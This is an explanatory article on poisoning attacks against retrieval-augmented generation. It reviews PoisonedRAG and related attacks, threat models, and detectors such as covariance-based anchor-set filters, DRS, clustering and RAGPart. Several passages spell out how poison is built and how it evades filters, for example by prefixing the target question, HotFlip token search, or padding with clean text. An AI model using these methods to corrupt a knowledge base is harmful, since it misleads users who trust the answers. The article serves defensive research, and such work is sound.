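# Threat models and defender assumptions in defences against retrieval corpus poisoning

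## How corpus poisoning works and what a defender may be assumed to have

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents placed in its input. A search component, the retriever, ranks passages from a collection of text, the corpus, by relevance to the question. The language model, here called the generator, then writes an answer from the highest-ranked passages. Facebook's AI research team introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). RAG lets a model use information that was not in its training data, such as newer facts or a company's private files, and editing a document costs far less than retraining a model.

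In corpus poisoning, an attacker who can add or edit documents writes text that the retriever will return for a chosen target question and that leads the generator to a false answer. The attacker does not change the model's weights or the user's wording. For *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 works on RAG security published up to April 2026, 56 of them mainly about defence. These defences differ a good deal in what they require of the defender. Some need the retriever's weights, some need a store of documents known to be clean, and some need only that most of the retrieved passages be unpoisoned. Whether a published defence would work in a particular deployment depends on these requirements and on the kind of attacker it assumes.

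### From corpus to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks of, for instance, a hundred words. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk length, since long chunks blur several subjects together and short ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, or embedding, which is typically a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. These embeddings go into a database.

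When a question q arrives, the embedding model E turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever scores every chunk d against it, commonly by the inner product:

s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

The retriever scores each chunk by multiplying the question's vector and the chunk's vector entry by entry and adding up the results. The generator then receives the k highest-scoring chunks (the top-k), the question, and an instruction to answer from the context. Experiments often set k to 5.

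Suppose embeddings have two entries instead of hundreds, k is 2, and the question "Who runs the company?" has the embedding (2, 1). The corpus holds four clean passages, and an attacker adds a fifth.

| Passage | Embedding | Inner product with (2, 1) | Rank before poisoning | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: names the chief executive | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B: history of the board | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
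| C: product list | (0, 2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D: canteen menu | (−1, 1) | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| P: names a false chief executive | (3, 1) | 7 | – | 1 |

Before the attack, the generator receives passages A and B. Afterwards it receives P, which makes a false statement, and A, which makes a true one, and its answer could follow either. A second poisoned passage like P would displace A too, leaving nothing in the context to contradict the false statement.

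The inner product favours longer vectors as well as those closer to the query's direction. Cosine similarity, the usual alternative, divides out the lengths. In the toy corpus, it would put B (0.95) ahead of A (0.89), with P still first at 0.99. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that retrieval by inner product is more vulnerable than retrieval by cosine similarity because it leaves an attacker more room to optimise.

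Real pipelines often add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the retriever's results before the final selection. Most attack results come from simpler systems. An attacker writes a document but the retriever ranks chunks, so a badly placed chunk boundary can separate the words that get a text retrieved from the claim it carries. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing poisoning methods lose much of their effect under realistic chunking and reranking, and presents an attack designed to survive both.

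### The two conditions

A poisoned document has to do two things. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, named them the retrieval condition (the document appears in the top-k for the target question) and the generation condition (the generator gives the attacker's answer when it reads the document). They define the attacker's aim over M target questions q₁ … q_M with chosen false answers a₁ … a_M. The attacker adds a set of texts P to the corpus D so as to maximise

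(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ G(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ P)) = aᵢ ]

where R returns the top-k, G is the generator, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. The quantity is the attack success rate: the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer. Zhang and colleagues add two relatives of this definition. In a denial-of-service attack the desired answer is a refusal such as "I don't know", and in a trigger-based one the system refuses any question that contains a certain word or phrase.

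Not every paper requires both conditions. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) counts a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever returns any poisoned document, that is, once R(q, D ∪ P) ∩ P is non-empty. By that definition, the attack in the toy corpus succeeds whatever the generator writes. The two criteria can give very different success rates. Zou and colleagues tested inserting copies of the target question with no false claim attached. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions answered from Wikipedia, the retriever returned these texts every time, but the generator gave the attacker's answer for 3% of the questions.

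### PoisonedRAG

Most later defences are tested against the attack that Zou and colleagues built. The attacker cannot read the corpus, query the generator or see the generator's parameters. The attacker has the retriever's weights in the white-box setting, but can neither see them nor query the retriever in the black-box setting. In both settings, the attacker knows the exact target questions and can insert a few texts into the corpus for each one, five by default.

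The construction splits each text into two parts, one per condition. For the generation part, the attacker gives a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) the question and the false answer and asks for a passage of about 30 words that supports that answer. The attacker then checks that a model reading the passage gives the false answer, and retries if it does not. This took one to three attempts on average. For the retrieval part, the black-box attacker puts the target question in front of the passage, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. Some detectors rely on this prefix and lose most of their power when it is deleted, as Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The white-box attacker starts with the same prefix and improves it with HotFlip, which uses the retriever's gradients to find the replacement tokens that would raise the similarity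 score most. Text produced by this kind of search is called optimised poison, while the black-box version is called fluent poison because it is ordinary prose throughout.

The black-box attack added five texts per question to a corpus of 2.7 million passages and produced the false answer for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. It reached 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which draws on web documents. The white-box attack did no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip slightly distorts the text's meaning, and that the pasted question may make the generator more likely to give the false answer, as well as aiding retrieval. Without the question, the generated passage alone reached 69% on Natural Questions, because the retriever missed about half of the poisoned texts. On HotpotQA, the passage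 alone reached 100%.

These figures come from tests on older generators such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and an attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When Zhang and colleagues reran the black-box attack with a language model as judge, it succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets. The retriever returned the poison as reliably as before, so the difference came from the generator or the success criterion. They also added passages to the corpus that stated the correct answer. Success fell to 11% with a moderate addition and 3% with a large one, mostly because correct passages displaced poison from the top-k. A corpus with many relevant passages on a subject is therefore harder to poison than the standard test sets, where a question may have only one or two.

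### What attackers are assumed to know and control

Every threat model here assumes that an attacker has some way of writing to the corpus. Zou and colleagues describe attackers who edit Wikipedia pages, publish web pages that a crawler collects, or work inside the company that owns the database. *DenialRAG* (2026) assumes that whoever deploys the system controls the retriever, the generator and the standing instructions, but that content may enter the corpus through editors, indexers, outside documents and colleagues. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a library such as FAISS, which finds the nearest vectors, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding system has to handle any permission checks.

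The number of poisoned documents matters more relative to k, the number of documents retrieved, than relative to the size of the corpus. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus, but they fill the top 5 if the retriever returns them all. Later attacks need only one document.

Papers differ in what they assume a "black-box" attacker can learn about the retriever. The black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the system, whereas that of Arzanipour and colleagues can query it freely and read the outputs. Kumar and Sahaym's attacker poses as a user and learns whether a given document reached the generator, which is enough to keep rewording a document until it gets past a filter. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker between these and the white-box one, who can obtain embeddings from an interface but has no access to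 the weights. This attacker averages the embeddings of the target questions and works backwards to a text whose embedding is close to that average.

An attacker may also not know the questions in advance. Of the thirteen attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare, ten target known questions. The other three, all trigger-based, need the retriever's weights because the attacker has to cover a whole region of possible questions instead of copying one. Xu and colleagues found that few defence papers address unknown targets. In their selection, 31 of 64 attack papers aim at unknown future questions or at records the attacker has yet to discover, but only 2 of 56 defence papers address such targets. A good result against PoisonedRAG shows only that a defence works when the attacker knows the exact wording of the question.

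Finally, threat models differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the defence. Kumar and Sahaym follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret, and assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its thresholds. Other threat models give the attacker less. *RAGSentinel* (2026) tests its filter, which reads the hidden states of a separate open model, against an attacker who knows the whole procedure but cannot query that model or compute its gradients. An attack designed with such knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and a defence tested only on ready-made poisoned texts has not been tested against one.

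### What defenders are assumed to have

Defenders' assumptions fall mostly along two scales: how much access they have to the retriever, and how much data they can trust.

| What the defender has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| **Retriever access** | |
| None: only the text of the returned passages | Reading the passages and comparing them with one another |
| Scores and embeddings | Looking for outliers or tight clusters among vectors; embedding altered copies of a document |
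| Weights, and so gradients | Measuring how much each word contributes to a document's score |
| Retraining | Changing the retriever so that it ranks poison lower |
| **Clean data** | |
| None | Fixed thresholds and comparisons within the retrieved set |
| A small calibration set | Setting a threshold from the scores of clean documents |
| A large trusted corpus | Modelling what normal documents look like and measuring departures from it |

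A defender's access to the retriever's gradients is independent of how many vetted documents it has. A firm that rents a hosted embedding model may own millions of vetted documents but have no access to gradients. A hobbyist who runs an open retriever on a web crawl can compute all the gradients but has no vetted documents.

Threat-model sections do not always show where a defence falls on the second scale. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng et al., 2025) presents the RAGuard filter and assumes that the defender knows neither how the attacker writes poisoned texts nor how many there are. But the filter blocks documents whose scores fall in the extreme tails of the scores of clean documents, so someone has to supply clean documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's rebuilt version, up to 200 were enough, and they state explicitly that this calibration set must contain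 no poison.

Some defences also require access to the generator's internals. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) detects poison from attention weights, which record how heavily the generator draws on each part of its input. It assumes the defender has those weights, the hidden states and a limited set of benign passages. For a closed generator such as GPT-4, it substitutes an open model, as *RAGSentinel* does. The defender then needs less access but must assume that poison affects the substitute much as it affects the deployed model.

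Many defences also limit how many of the retrieved passages may be poisoned. *RAGSentinel* and *Through the Stealth Lens* both require fewer than half, while *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) requires only that at least one be benign. The default experiment in this literature breaks the majority condition, because the standard attack, PoisonedRAG, inserts five texts, and the retriever returns nearly all of them at the usual k of five. Detection can fail in such cases. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), a detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 outputs containing the attacker's answer when one passage in the context was poisoned, and none when five were.

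### Why the two sets of assumptions go together

An attacker often has the same advantages as the defender. Zou and colleagues justify their white-box setting with ChatRTX, an Nvidia product whose default retriever anyone can download. The operator of such a system can use the retriever's gradients to inspect suspicious documents, but an attacker can use the same gradients to write them. It would be odd to assume that the defender has an open retriever and then test only against an attacker who has never seen it. *GuardRAG* (2026) therefore assumes an attacker who has the retriever's parameters and the users' queries, though not the generator's weights. If the embedding model is hosted and proprietary, neither side can compute its gradients, but both can use a surrogate retriever, an open model that stands in for the one they cannot see.

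A defence may also assume that the attacker used a particular capability. For example, looking for words that raise a document's score implausibly makes sense if the attacker searched for such words, but a plausible article written in plain English won't contain them. Xu and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of signals, in which many defences expect poison to look anomalous while attacks have moved towards fluent text that fits the corpus.

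Whether a defender can assume clean data also depends on the attacker's write access. If the defender draws a reference sample from the live corpus when the attacker could already write to it, the sample may contain poisoned documents. The assumption is sound only if the documents came from a source the attacker could not write to, or from a time before the attacker had access.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

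The measured attack success rate depends on whether an answer counts when it contains the attacker's string or only when it endorses the false claim. Dahal and Xiong scored the same outputs both ways, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each. Without a defence, 60 answers contained the string, but a language model used as a judge classed only 35 as endorsing the claim. With TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved passages and then has the model resolve conflicts among them, the string count stayed at 60, but endorsements fell by about two thirds, to 11. Many of the defended answers mentioned the false claim in order to reject it.

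A detector gives each document a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it blocks. The operating point is the threshold used in deployment, together with the two rates it produces. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, and it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

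Suppose five clean documents score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and four poisoned ones score 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. The poisoned document scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned document, so the AUROC is 0.95.

| Threshold | Poison let through | Miss rate | Clean blocked | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.95 |
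| 0.35 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.22 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.95 |

The same detector, with an excellent AUROC, stops all of the poison or a quarter of it, depending on the threshold the operator has to choose in advance. False positives also remove sound passages that may have held the answer. At a false positive rate of 10%, with five passages retrieved per question (k = 5), the system loses an average of one sound passage every two questions.

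Operators rarely have labelled poison to help them choose a threshold, so they usually score a calibration set of clean documents and put the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile, aiming to block 1% of clean documents. The share actually blocked can differ. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym with a 1% target, a filter based on perplexity (how improbable a language model finds a text) blocked 0.3% of clean documents, while an outlier detector named DRS blocked 10.3%. Small calibration sets make such gaps more likely. With 50 documents, the 99th percentile is in effect the highest score, so one unusual clean document determines the threshold.

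## Detecting outliers against a trusted clean corpus

An organisation that fills its corpus from public websites can screen each document before adding it. It can compare the document's embedding with those of documents it already trusts, and reject the document if its embedding is too far from them. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops a detector of this kind for medical and legal question answering. The detector examines each document once, before any user asks a question, so it does not slow down answers. However, it needs a trusted clean corpus, and the quality of its scores depends on the quality of that corpus.

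### What the detector requires

The defender in Xian and colleagues' paper is a service provider with full access to the retriever. The provider gathers documents from public websites and wants to catch poisoned ones before they enter its corpus. The researchers assume that the provider already has "a collection of clean documents associated with a set of targeted queries", which they call the anchor set.

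The provider therefore needs poison-free documents and must know which questions to protect. A hospital service might choose a few hundred common questions about drug doses and collect vetted passages for each. It would have no anchor documents for a question nobody thought of, and the paper's assumptions do not cover an attack on that question.

The detector needs the retriever's embeddings but not its weights or gradients, so a provider that rents a hosted embedding model could run it too. Like the defender, the attacker can query the retriever and see embeddings, but cannot see or change the retriever's parameters. The attacker can also add documents and knows the target questions, or at least questions with the same meaning.

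### A question with a text attached

To make a poisoned document, the attacker writes a target question q and appends a text p. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack builds documents the same way, but its appended text always supports a false answer to the question, whereas here p can be about anything. Xian and colleagues tried five kinds of text: invented personal details, invented diagnoses, and false-answer passages written for questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. One of these passages claims that the Dutch wear purple on their national holiday.

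The experiments covered all 225 combinations of the five kinds of text, three medical corpora, three retrievers and five sets of medical questions. The corpora ranged from about 126,000 textbook passages to a sample of 2 million abstracts from PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers. The retrievers were Contriever (general-purpose), SPECTER (for scientific papers) and MedCPT (for biomedical text). The experiments tested only retrieval, not generation, and an attack counted as successful if the retriever ranked the poisoned document first or second for its question.

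Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. They were at least 95% in every combination that used MedQA, a set of exam questions that describe a patient's case and average 177 tokens. With Contriever on BioASQ, whose questions average 17 tokens, they were about 60%. Xian and colleagues suggest that the appended text has less influence on the document's meaning when the question is long. Length can't fully explain the difference, because the other two retrievers returned 80% to 99% of the poison for the same BioASQ questions. Success rates were 78% to 92% in a smaller test on legal questions.

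The attack also worked when GPT-4 paraphrased the users' questions, with a success rate of 80% or higher in 32 of the 45 combinations tested. An attacker therefore does not need to know the exact wording of a question if they can guess roughly what doctors will ask.

### Why the poison stays close to the question

It is not obvious that a document ending in a passage about Dutch holidays should rank first for a question about chest pain. Xian and colleagues explain it by a regularity that they call orthogonal augmentation. Let f be the embedding model, and let q and p be two texts whose embeddings are close to perpendicular. When p follows q in a single document, the embedding of the joined text is roughly

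f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, where f(q) · v ≈ 0

Here ⊕ means joining the two texts. The appended text does move the embedding, but it moves it sideways, at nearly a right angle to the question's embedding. The inner product with the question therefore hardly changes:

f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

Suppose the question's embedding is (3, 0), and appending text to the question produces a poisoned document with embedding (3, 1). The question's inner product is 9 both with itself and with the poisoned document. Cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.95 because the added second component lengthens the vector.

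Xian and colleagues measured the angle between this movement and the question's embedding for several groups of medical questions and appended texts. The group averages were 93° to 99° with Contriever and 96° to 99° with MedCPT. With Contriever, the angle was closest to 90° when the two texts were least alike. With MedCPT, the movement was nearly perpendicular even for texts whose inner product with the question was 70% or more of the question's inner product with itself, so the texts seem to require less dissimilarity than the stated condition implies. Texts can also be related when the angle between them is wide. Two random batches of MedQA questions were about 70° apart, although all the questions concerned medicine.

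The attack also benefits from the low scores of the clean passages it must outrank. With Contriever, the clean passages retrieved for a question lay 69° to 72° from it on average, and their inner product with the question was 15% to 28% of the question's inner product with itself. In the small example, a clean passage at (1, 2.7) would be 70° from the question and have an inner product of 3, far below the poison's 9.

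### A distance that allows for the shape of the clean data

The poisoned document therefore stays near the question, which is usually some way from the clean documents. Ordinary distance is a poor measure of this gap because clean embeddings do not spread equally in all directions. They may vary a lot along some directions, for instance with subject or length, and hardly at all along others. A small departure in a direction where clean documents almost never differ is much stronger evidence of poisoning than a large one in a direction where they routinely differ.

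The detector takes the following steps:

1. It embeds the anchor documents and computes their mean, μ.
2. It computes their covariance matrix S, which records how much each entry of the embedding varies and how the entries vary together.
3. It adjusts S slightly to make it safe to invert, which gives Σ.
4. It scores a new document with embedding X by s(X) = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ).
5. It rejects the document if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the anchor documents' own scores.

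The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the entries vary independently, it equals the squared departure along each axis divided by the clean variance along that axis, summed over all axes.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and clean documents have mean (6, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Two new documents each lie 0.5 from the mean, one along each axis.

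| New document | Vector norm | Euclidean distance from the mean | Covariance-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6.5, 0) | 6.50 | 0.5 | 0.5² / 4 = 0.0625 |
| (6, 0.5) | 6.02 | 0.5 | 0.5² / 0.01 = 25 |

The norm is the length of the vector. Most clean documents here have norms between 2 and 10, so neither new document stands out, with norms of 6.50 and 6.02. Euclidean distance from the mean doesn't flag them either, because both are closer to the mean than a typical clean document, which is about 2 away. The covariance-based score puts the second document far outside the clean range. If the clean embeddings follow a normal distribution, the 95th percentile of their scores is about 6.

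Xian and colleagues argue that poison resembles the second document because questions tend to be perpendicular to clean passages, while poison stays near its question. This explanation fits Contriever better than MedCPT, whose clean passages lay only 41° to 52° from the question in most question sets. The detector still worked with MedCPT because it depends only on poison differing from the clean documents along directions in which those documents vary little.

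The adjustment in step 3 is known as shrinkage. It mixes the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S) / d) I

Here d is the number of entries in an embedding, Tr(S) is the sum of the variances along all d axes, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the defender picks by cross-validation. Shrinkage raises very small variances, which would otherwise produce enormous scores when the detector divides by them. But it also makes the measure more like Euclidean distance, so in the example the second document's score falls from 25 to 8.3 at β = 0.01 and to 1.2 at β = 0.1. Detection on real embeddings was far less sensitive to β, at 99% for values up to 0.01 and between 95% and 98% at 0.2.

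### How much poison it caught

Across the medical tests with MedCPT and SPECTER, the covariance-based detector caught over 98% of the poisoned documents, while a check on the vector norm caught fewer than half. With Contriever, the norm check caught over 95%, about as many as the covariance-based detector. Xian and colleagues think this is because Contriever gives longer documents longer vectors, and the poisoned documents differed in length from the clean ones. The norm check was in effect measuring length, which an attacker can easily change. In a separate test on PoisonedRAG, the covariance-based detector filtered out more than 95% of the poisoned documents.

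The threshold is set to reject 5% of the anchor documents, but Xian and colleagues do not report how many other clean documents it would reject. If a provider added a million clean pages, even a 5% rejection rate would mean turning away 50,000 of them or paying someone to check them.

The poison was also quite easy to tell apart from a medical passage. Every poisoned document began with a question, and most then moved to an unrelated subject. A detector given only textbook prose as clean examples may be flagging the question format as much as the false content. If so, it would tend to reject legitimate FAQ pages unless the anchor set included some, and it would be less effective against poison that doesn't begin with a question.

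### DRS and the number of clean documents

Xian, Wang, You and Qi proposed a closely related detector, Directional Relative Shift (DRS), in an unpublished submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt it for an October 2026 preprint. In their account, the defender collects the 50 highest-ranked clean documents for each of a set of questions and computes the covariance matrix of their embeddings. The defender then finds the directions in which the clean documents vary least, which are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. A new document's score depends on how far it has shifted along those directions. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the clean documents' scores.

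In the two-dimensional example, DRS would measure only the second axis. Xian and colleagues' detector uses every direction and gives more weight to those with low variance. Both methods depend on estimating small variances accurately, which requires many clean documents.

In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym mistakenly fitted DRS on 199 clean documents, too few for their retriever's 384-entry embeddings. DRS seemed to miss almost no medical poison, but only because it also blocked 94.5% of the clean medical documents. After they corrected the fit, it blocked 3.5% of the clean documents and missed 70% of the poison. Results on the other three corpora changed in the same way.

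| Corpus | Clean documents blocked, faulty fit | Clean documents blocked, corrected fit | Poison missed, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 94.5% | 3.5% | 70.0% |
| Financial | 66.9% | 9.4% | 83.3% |
| Legal | 51.7% | 12.8% | 81.6% |
| General (Natural Questions) | 98.5% | 15.4% | 85.4% |

The faulty fit estimated a covariance in 384 dimensions from only 199 documents. Those documents can vary in at most 198 directions, just as two points vary only along the line between them. The estimated variance in the other 186 directions is zero, and DRS picks exactly those directions as the most informative. New clean documents do vary there, which looks infinitely unusual against a variance of zero, so DRS flagged them. The draft's second fault was setting the threshold using different directions from those in the deployed detector.

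Having slightly more documents than dimensions does not solve the problem, because the estimated directions still fit the particular documents used and give them lower scores than new documents from the same source. For a covariance-based score without shrinkage, standard results for normally distributed data give the size of this gap. The table below assumes 384 dimensions and a threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitted documents' scores, which is intended to block 5% of clean documents.

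| Clean documents used | Documents per dimension | Average score of those documents | Average score of new clean documents | New clean documents blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3 | 383 | 1,684 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 384 | 625 | over 99% |
| 3,840 | 10 | 384 | 427 | nearly half |
| 38,400 | 100 | 384 | 388 | about 7% |

Shrinkage reduces the gap, and real embeddings are not normally distributed, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not predict how a deployed detector would behave. They show why a defender should set the threshold on clean documents that were not used to estimate the covariance. Kumar and Sahaym's corrected version does this by using one half of the calibration documents to define the directions and the other half to set the threshold. They report that the published DRS protocol uses the same documents for both. The detector of Xian and colleagues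 does too. Their three retrievers have 768-dimensional embeddings, so ten documents per dimension would require 7,680 vetted documents.

A held-out threshold limits how many clean documents are blocked, but it doesn't make poorly estimated directions more informative. Even the corrected fit used 20 questions with 50 documents each, split in half, which gives at most 500 documents for 384 dimensions. With more clean data, DRS might therefore have caught more poison. The preprint's miss rates come from its own reimplementation of DRS, not the original code, and it used one small general-purpose retriever and 40 test questions per corpus. Kumar and Sahaym also generated the medical poison from a template. The results therefore don't show how DRS would perform with a medical retriever and a large clean corpus.

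Two further tests changed the poison but not the detector. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the front of the Natural Questions poison, the share that DRS missed rose from 85% to 93%. When they padded the medical poison with sentences from clean documents, the share missed rose from 70% to 99%, and the retriever still returned 84% of the padded documents for their target questions. The padding plausibly moves a document's embedding towards those of clean documents. An attacker can do this with ordinary text on the right subject, without knowing the covariance matrix.

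### When the reference set contains poison

The methods so far assume that every reference document is clean. Suppose instead that a calibration set of 1,000 documents contains 20 poisoned ones, and that these have the 20 highest scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile leaves only ten of them above it, so the detector will accept new poisoned documents that resemble the other ten. The operator would see nothing wrong, because exactly 1% of the calibration set exceeds the threshold, as intended.

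The damage depends on how the share of poison compares with the share of documents that the threshold is meant to block.

| Poisoned documents among 1,000 | Effect on a 99th-percentile threshold | Effect on a 95th-percentile threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Blocks all 5, and 0.5% of the clean documents | Blocks all 5, and 4.5% of the clean documents |
| 20 | Falls among the poison | Blocks all 20, and 3.1% of the clean documents |
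| 100 | Falls among the poison | Falls among the poison |

Xian and colleagues' 95th-percentile threshold tolerates more contamination than the 99th-percentile one in DRS, but blocks more clean documents when there is none.

Poison in the reference set also distorts the mean and the covariance. In the two-dimensional example, a poisoned document displaced by 0.5 along the second axis scored 25. If 2% of the reference documents share that displacement, the mean moves towards them and the estimated variance along the second axis rises from 0.01 to 0.0149, so the score drops to 16. If 10% share it, the score drops to 6, about the level of the original threshold. Statisticians call this effect, in which outliers widen the estimate of what is normal until they fall within it, masking.

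A corpus that is almost entirely clean can still yield an anchor set that is 2% or 10% poisoned, if the attacker and the defender have chosen the same questions. Five poisoned texts may make up only 0.0002% of a corpus, but the defender does not sample the corpus at random. The obvious way to collect documents "associated with" the protected questions is to search for those questions and keep the top results, which is where poisoned documents are written to appear. With 20 questions and 50 results for each, one poisoned document per question produces the 20 in 1,000 of the example. PoisonedRAG's default of five per question would produce 100 in 1,000.

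Xian and colleagues do not test an anchor set that contains poison, and Kumar and Sahaym assume that it contains none. Robust covariance estimators could help because they fit only the most tightly grouped part of the data, which reduces the influence of a small contaminated group. But discarding the rest of the data worsens the shortage of documents per dimension.

### When the reference set is out of date or off the subject

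An attacker cannot contaminate a reference set they could never write to, but the set may not resemble documents that arrive later. Articles about a new disease, for example, may differ from older medical text along directions in which the older text hardly varied. In the two-dimensional example, a legitimate article displaced by 0.3 along the second axis scores 9 and fails the test. The score measures how unfamiliar a document is, so it cannot distinguish a new subject from an attack.

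A reference set that is too broad lets poisoned documents through. If it mixes medicine, law and cookery, it has a large variance in many directions, so a document has to be very unusual to stand out. This may be why Xian and colleagues tie the anchor set to particular questions. A narrow set makes the detector more sensitive, but the defender then needs a separate set for each subject, with enough documents in each to estimate its covariance.

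Kumar and Sahaym's results suggest that DRS can block too many clean documents even after a modest change of subject, much milder than a change of year or profession. They calibrated DRS on clean documents retrieved for 20 questions and tested it on documents retrieved from the same corpus for 40 other questions. The threshold was set to block 1% of clean documents but blocked between 3.5% and 15.4%. Some of that excess may come from estimating a 99th percentile from only a few hundred documents.

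Updating the reference set regularly would reduce drift, but each update could also let poison in. If the provider adds every document that passes the detector, an attacker can start with documents that score just below the threshold. Once added, these raise the variance in their direction, so slightly more extreme documents will pass next time. A provider can prevent this by having people vet the additions, which is slow, or by taking them only from sources that outsiders cannot edit. Whether a firm has such a source depends on how it keeps its internal documents.

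### Detecting poison without a clean reference

Some detectors avoid these difficulties by comparing suspicious documents with one another, because many attacks insert several texts for the same question, all making the same false claim. *GuardRAG* measures how tightly such texts group together in 900 cases covering three attacks and three datasets. The poisoned documents were closer to one another than to the benign documents in 896 cases, and a standard clustering method put all the retrieved poisoned documents in a single cluster in 862.

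*GuardRAG* uses this pattern after retrieval. It retrieves more documents than it needs, removes duplicates, groups the rest by similarity, and discards clusters that look suspicious. It compares the documents retrieved for the current question with one another, so an old or contaminated reference set does not affect it. But the contrast between poisoned and benign documents weakens as the number of poisoned documents falls, and a single poisoned document has no others to cluster with. Benign documents can also form a tight group, for instance when several newspapers rewrite the same press release.

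Removing duplicates is simpler and can be done before documents enter the corpus. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter that removes exact copies and documents with nearly identical embeddings. It blocked no clean medical documents, but it missed 50% of the poisoned medical texts and 68% of the poisoned texts for Natural Questions. Much of its success depended on all five poisoned texts for each target question containing that question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the Natural Questions poison, the filter missed 99%.

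Arzanipour and colleagues describe a defence that computes how strongly documents respond to a sample of questions and removes documents with "narrow support", meaning those that respond to only a few. A text written for one target question would fit that description, even if it were the only poisoned document in the corpus, but so would a legitimate page about a rare disease. The defender needs no clean documents, but the sample must resemble what users will ask, including rare questions for which only one or two documents are relevant.

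## Re-embedding documents in pieces: RAGPart and RAGMask

A poisoned document often ranks highly because of a small part of its text, such as a copy of the target question at the front. An ordinary passage on the subject resembles the question more evenly throughout. In December 2025, Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defences that exploit this difference. RAGPart embeds every document in pieces before any question arrives. RAGMask takes the top search results for a question and embeds them again with pieces missing.

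Both defences use the retriever only as a function that turns text into a vector. The defender does not need the retriever's weights or gradients, a clean corpus or any change to the generator. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that certified aggregation, by contrast, calls the generator several times per question.

The threat model for RAGPart and RAGMask is an attacker who adds text to a document so that it is retrieved for a question it would not normally be retrieved for. For example, a seller might add text to a product listing so that it appears when shoppers search for something else.

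### How RAGPart works

RAGPart takes the following steps:

1. It splits each document into N fragments of equal length and embeds each fragment.
2. For every possible choice of k fragments, it averages their embeddings. (Here k is the number of fragments in an average, not the number of passages retrieved.)
3. It builds one index per choice. One index holds the average of fragments 1, 2 and 3 of every document, another the average of fragments 1, 2 and 4, and so on.
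4. When a question arrives, it searches every index and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

Averaging weakens a poisoned fragment because the inner product with an average is the average of the inner products:

q · (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3 = (q · e₁ + q · e₂ + q · e₃)/3

Suppose the question's embedding is (3, 0). One fragment of a poisoned document copies the question and has the same embedding, so it scores 9. Two other fragments are about something else, have the embedding (0, 1) and score 0. The average of the three embeddings scores 3. A relevant clean document whose fragments score 5, 4 and 3 scores 4 overall and outranks the poisoned one.

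Joining the fragments as text and embedding the result would not have this effect. Xian and colleagues found that appending text to a question moves the embedding almost at right angles to the question's own, so the joined text would have an embedding of roughly (3, 1) and still score 9.

With N = 5 and k = 3, there are ten possible averages, and a single poisoned fragment appears in six of them. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that an average containing one poisoned fragment will not be retrieved but that an average containing two will. They also require that the poison get fewer than half of the averages retrieved.

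| Poisoned fragments out of 5 | Combinations with at least one | Combinations with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

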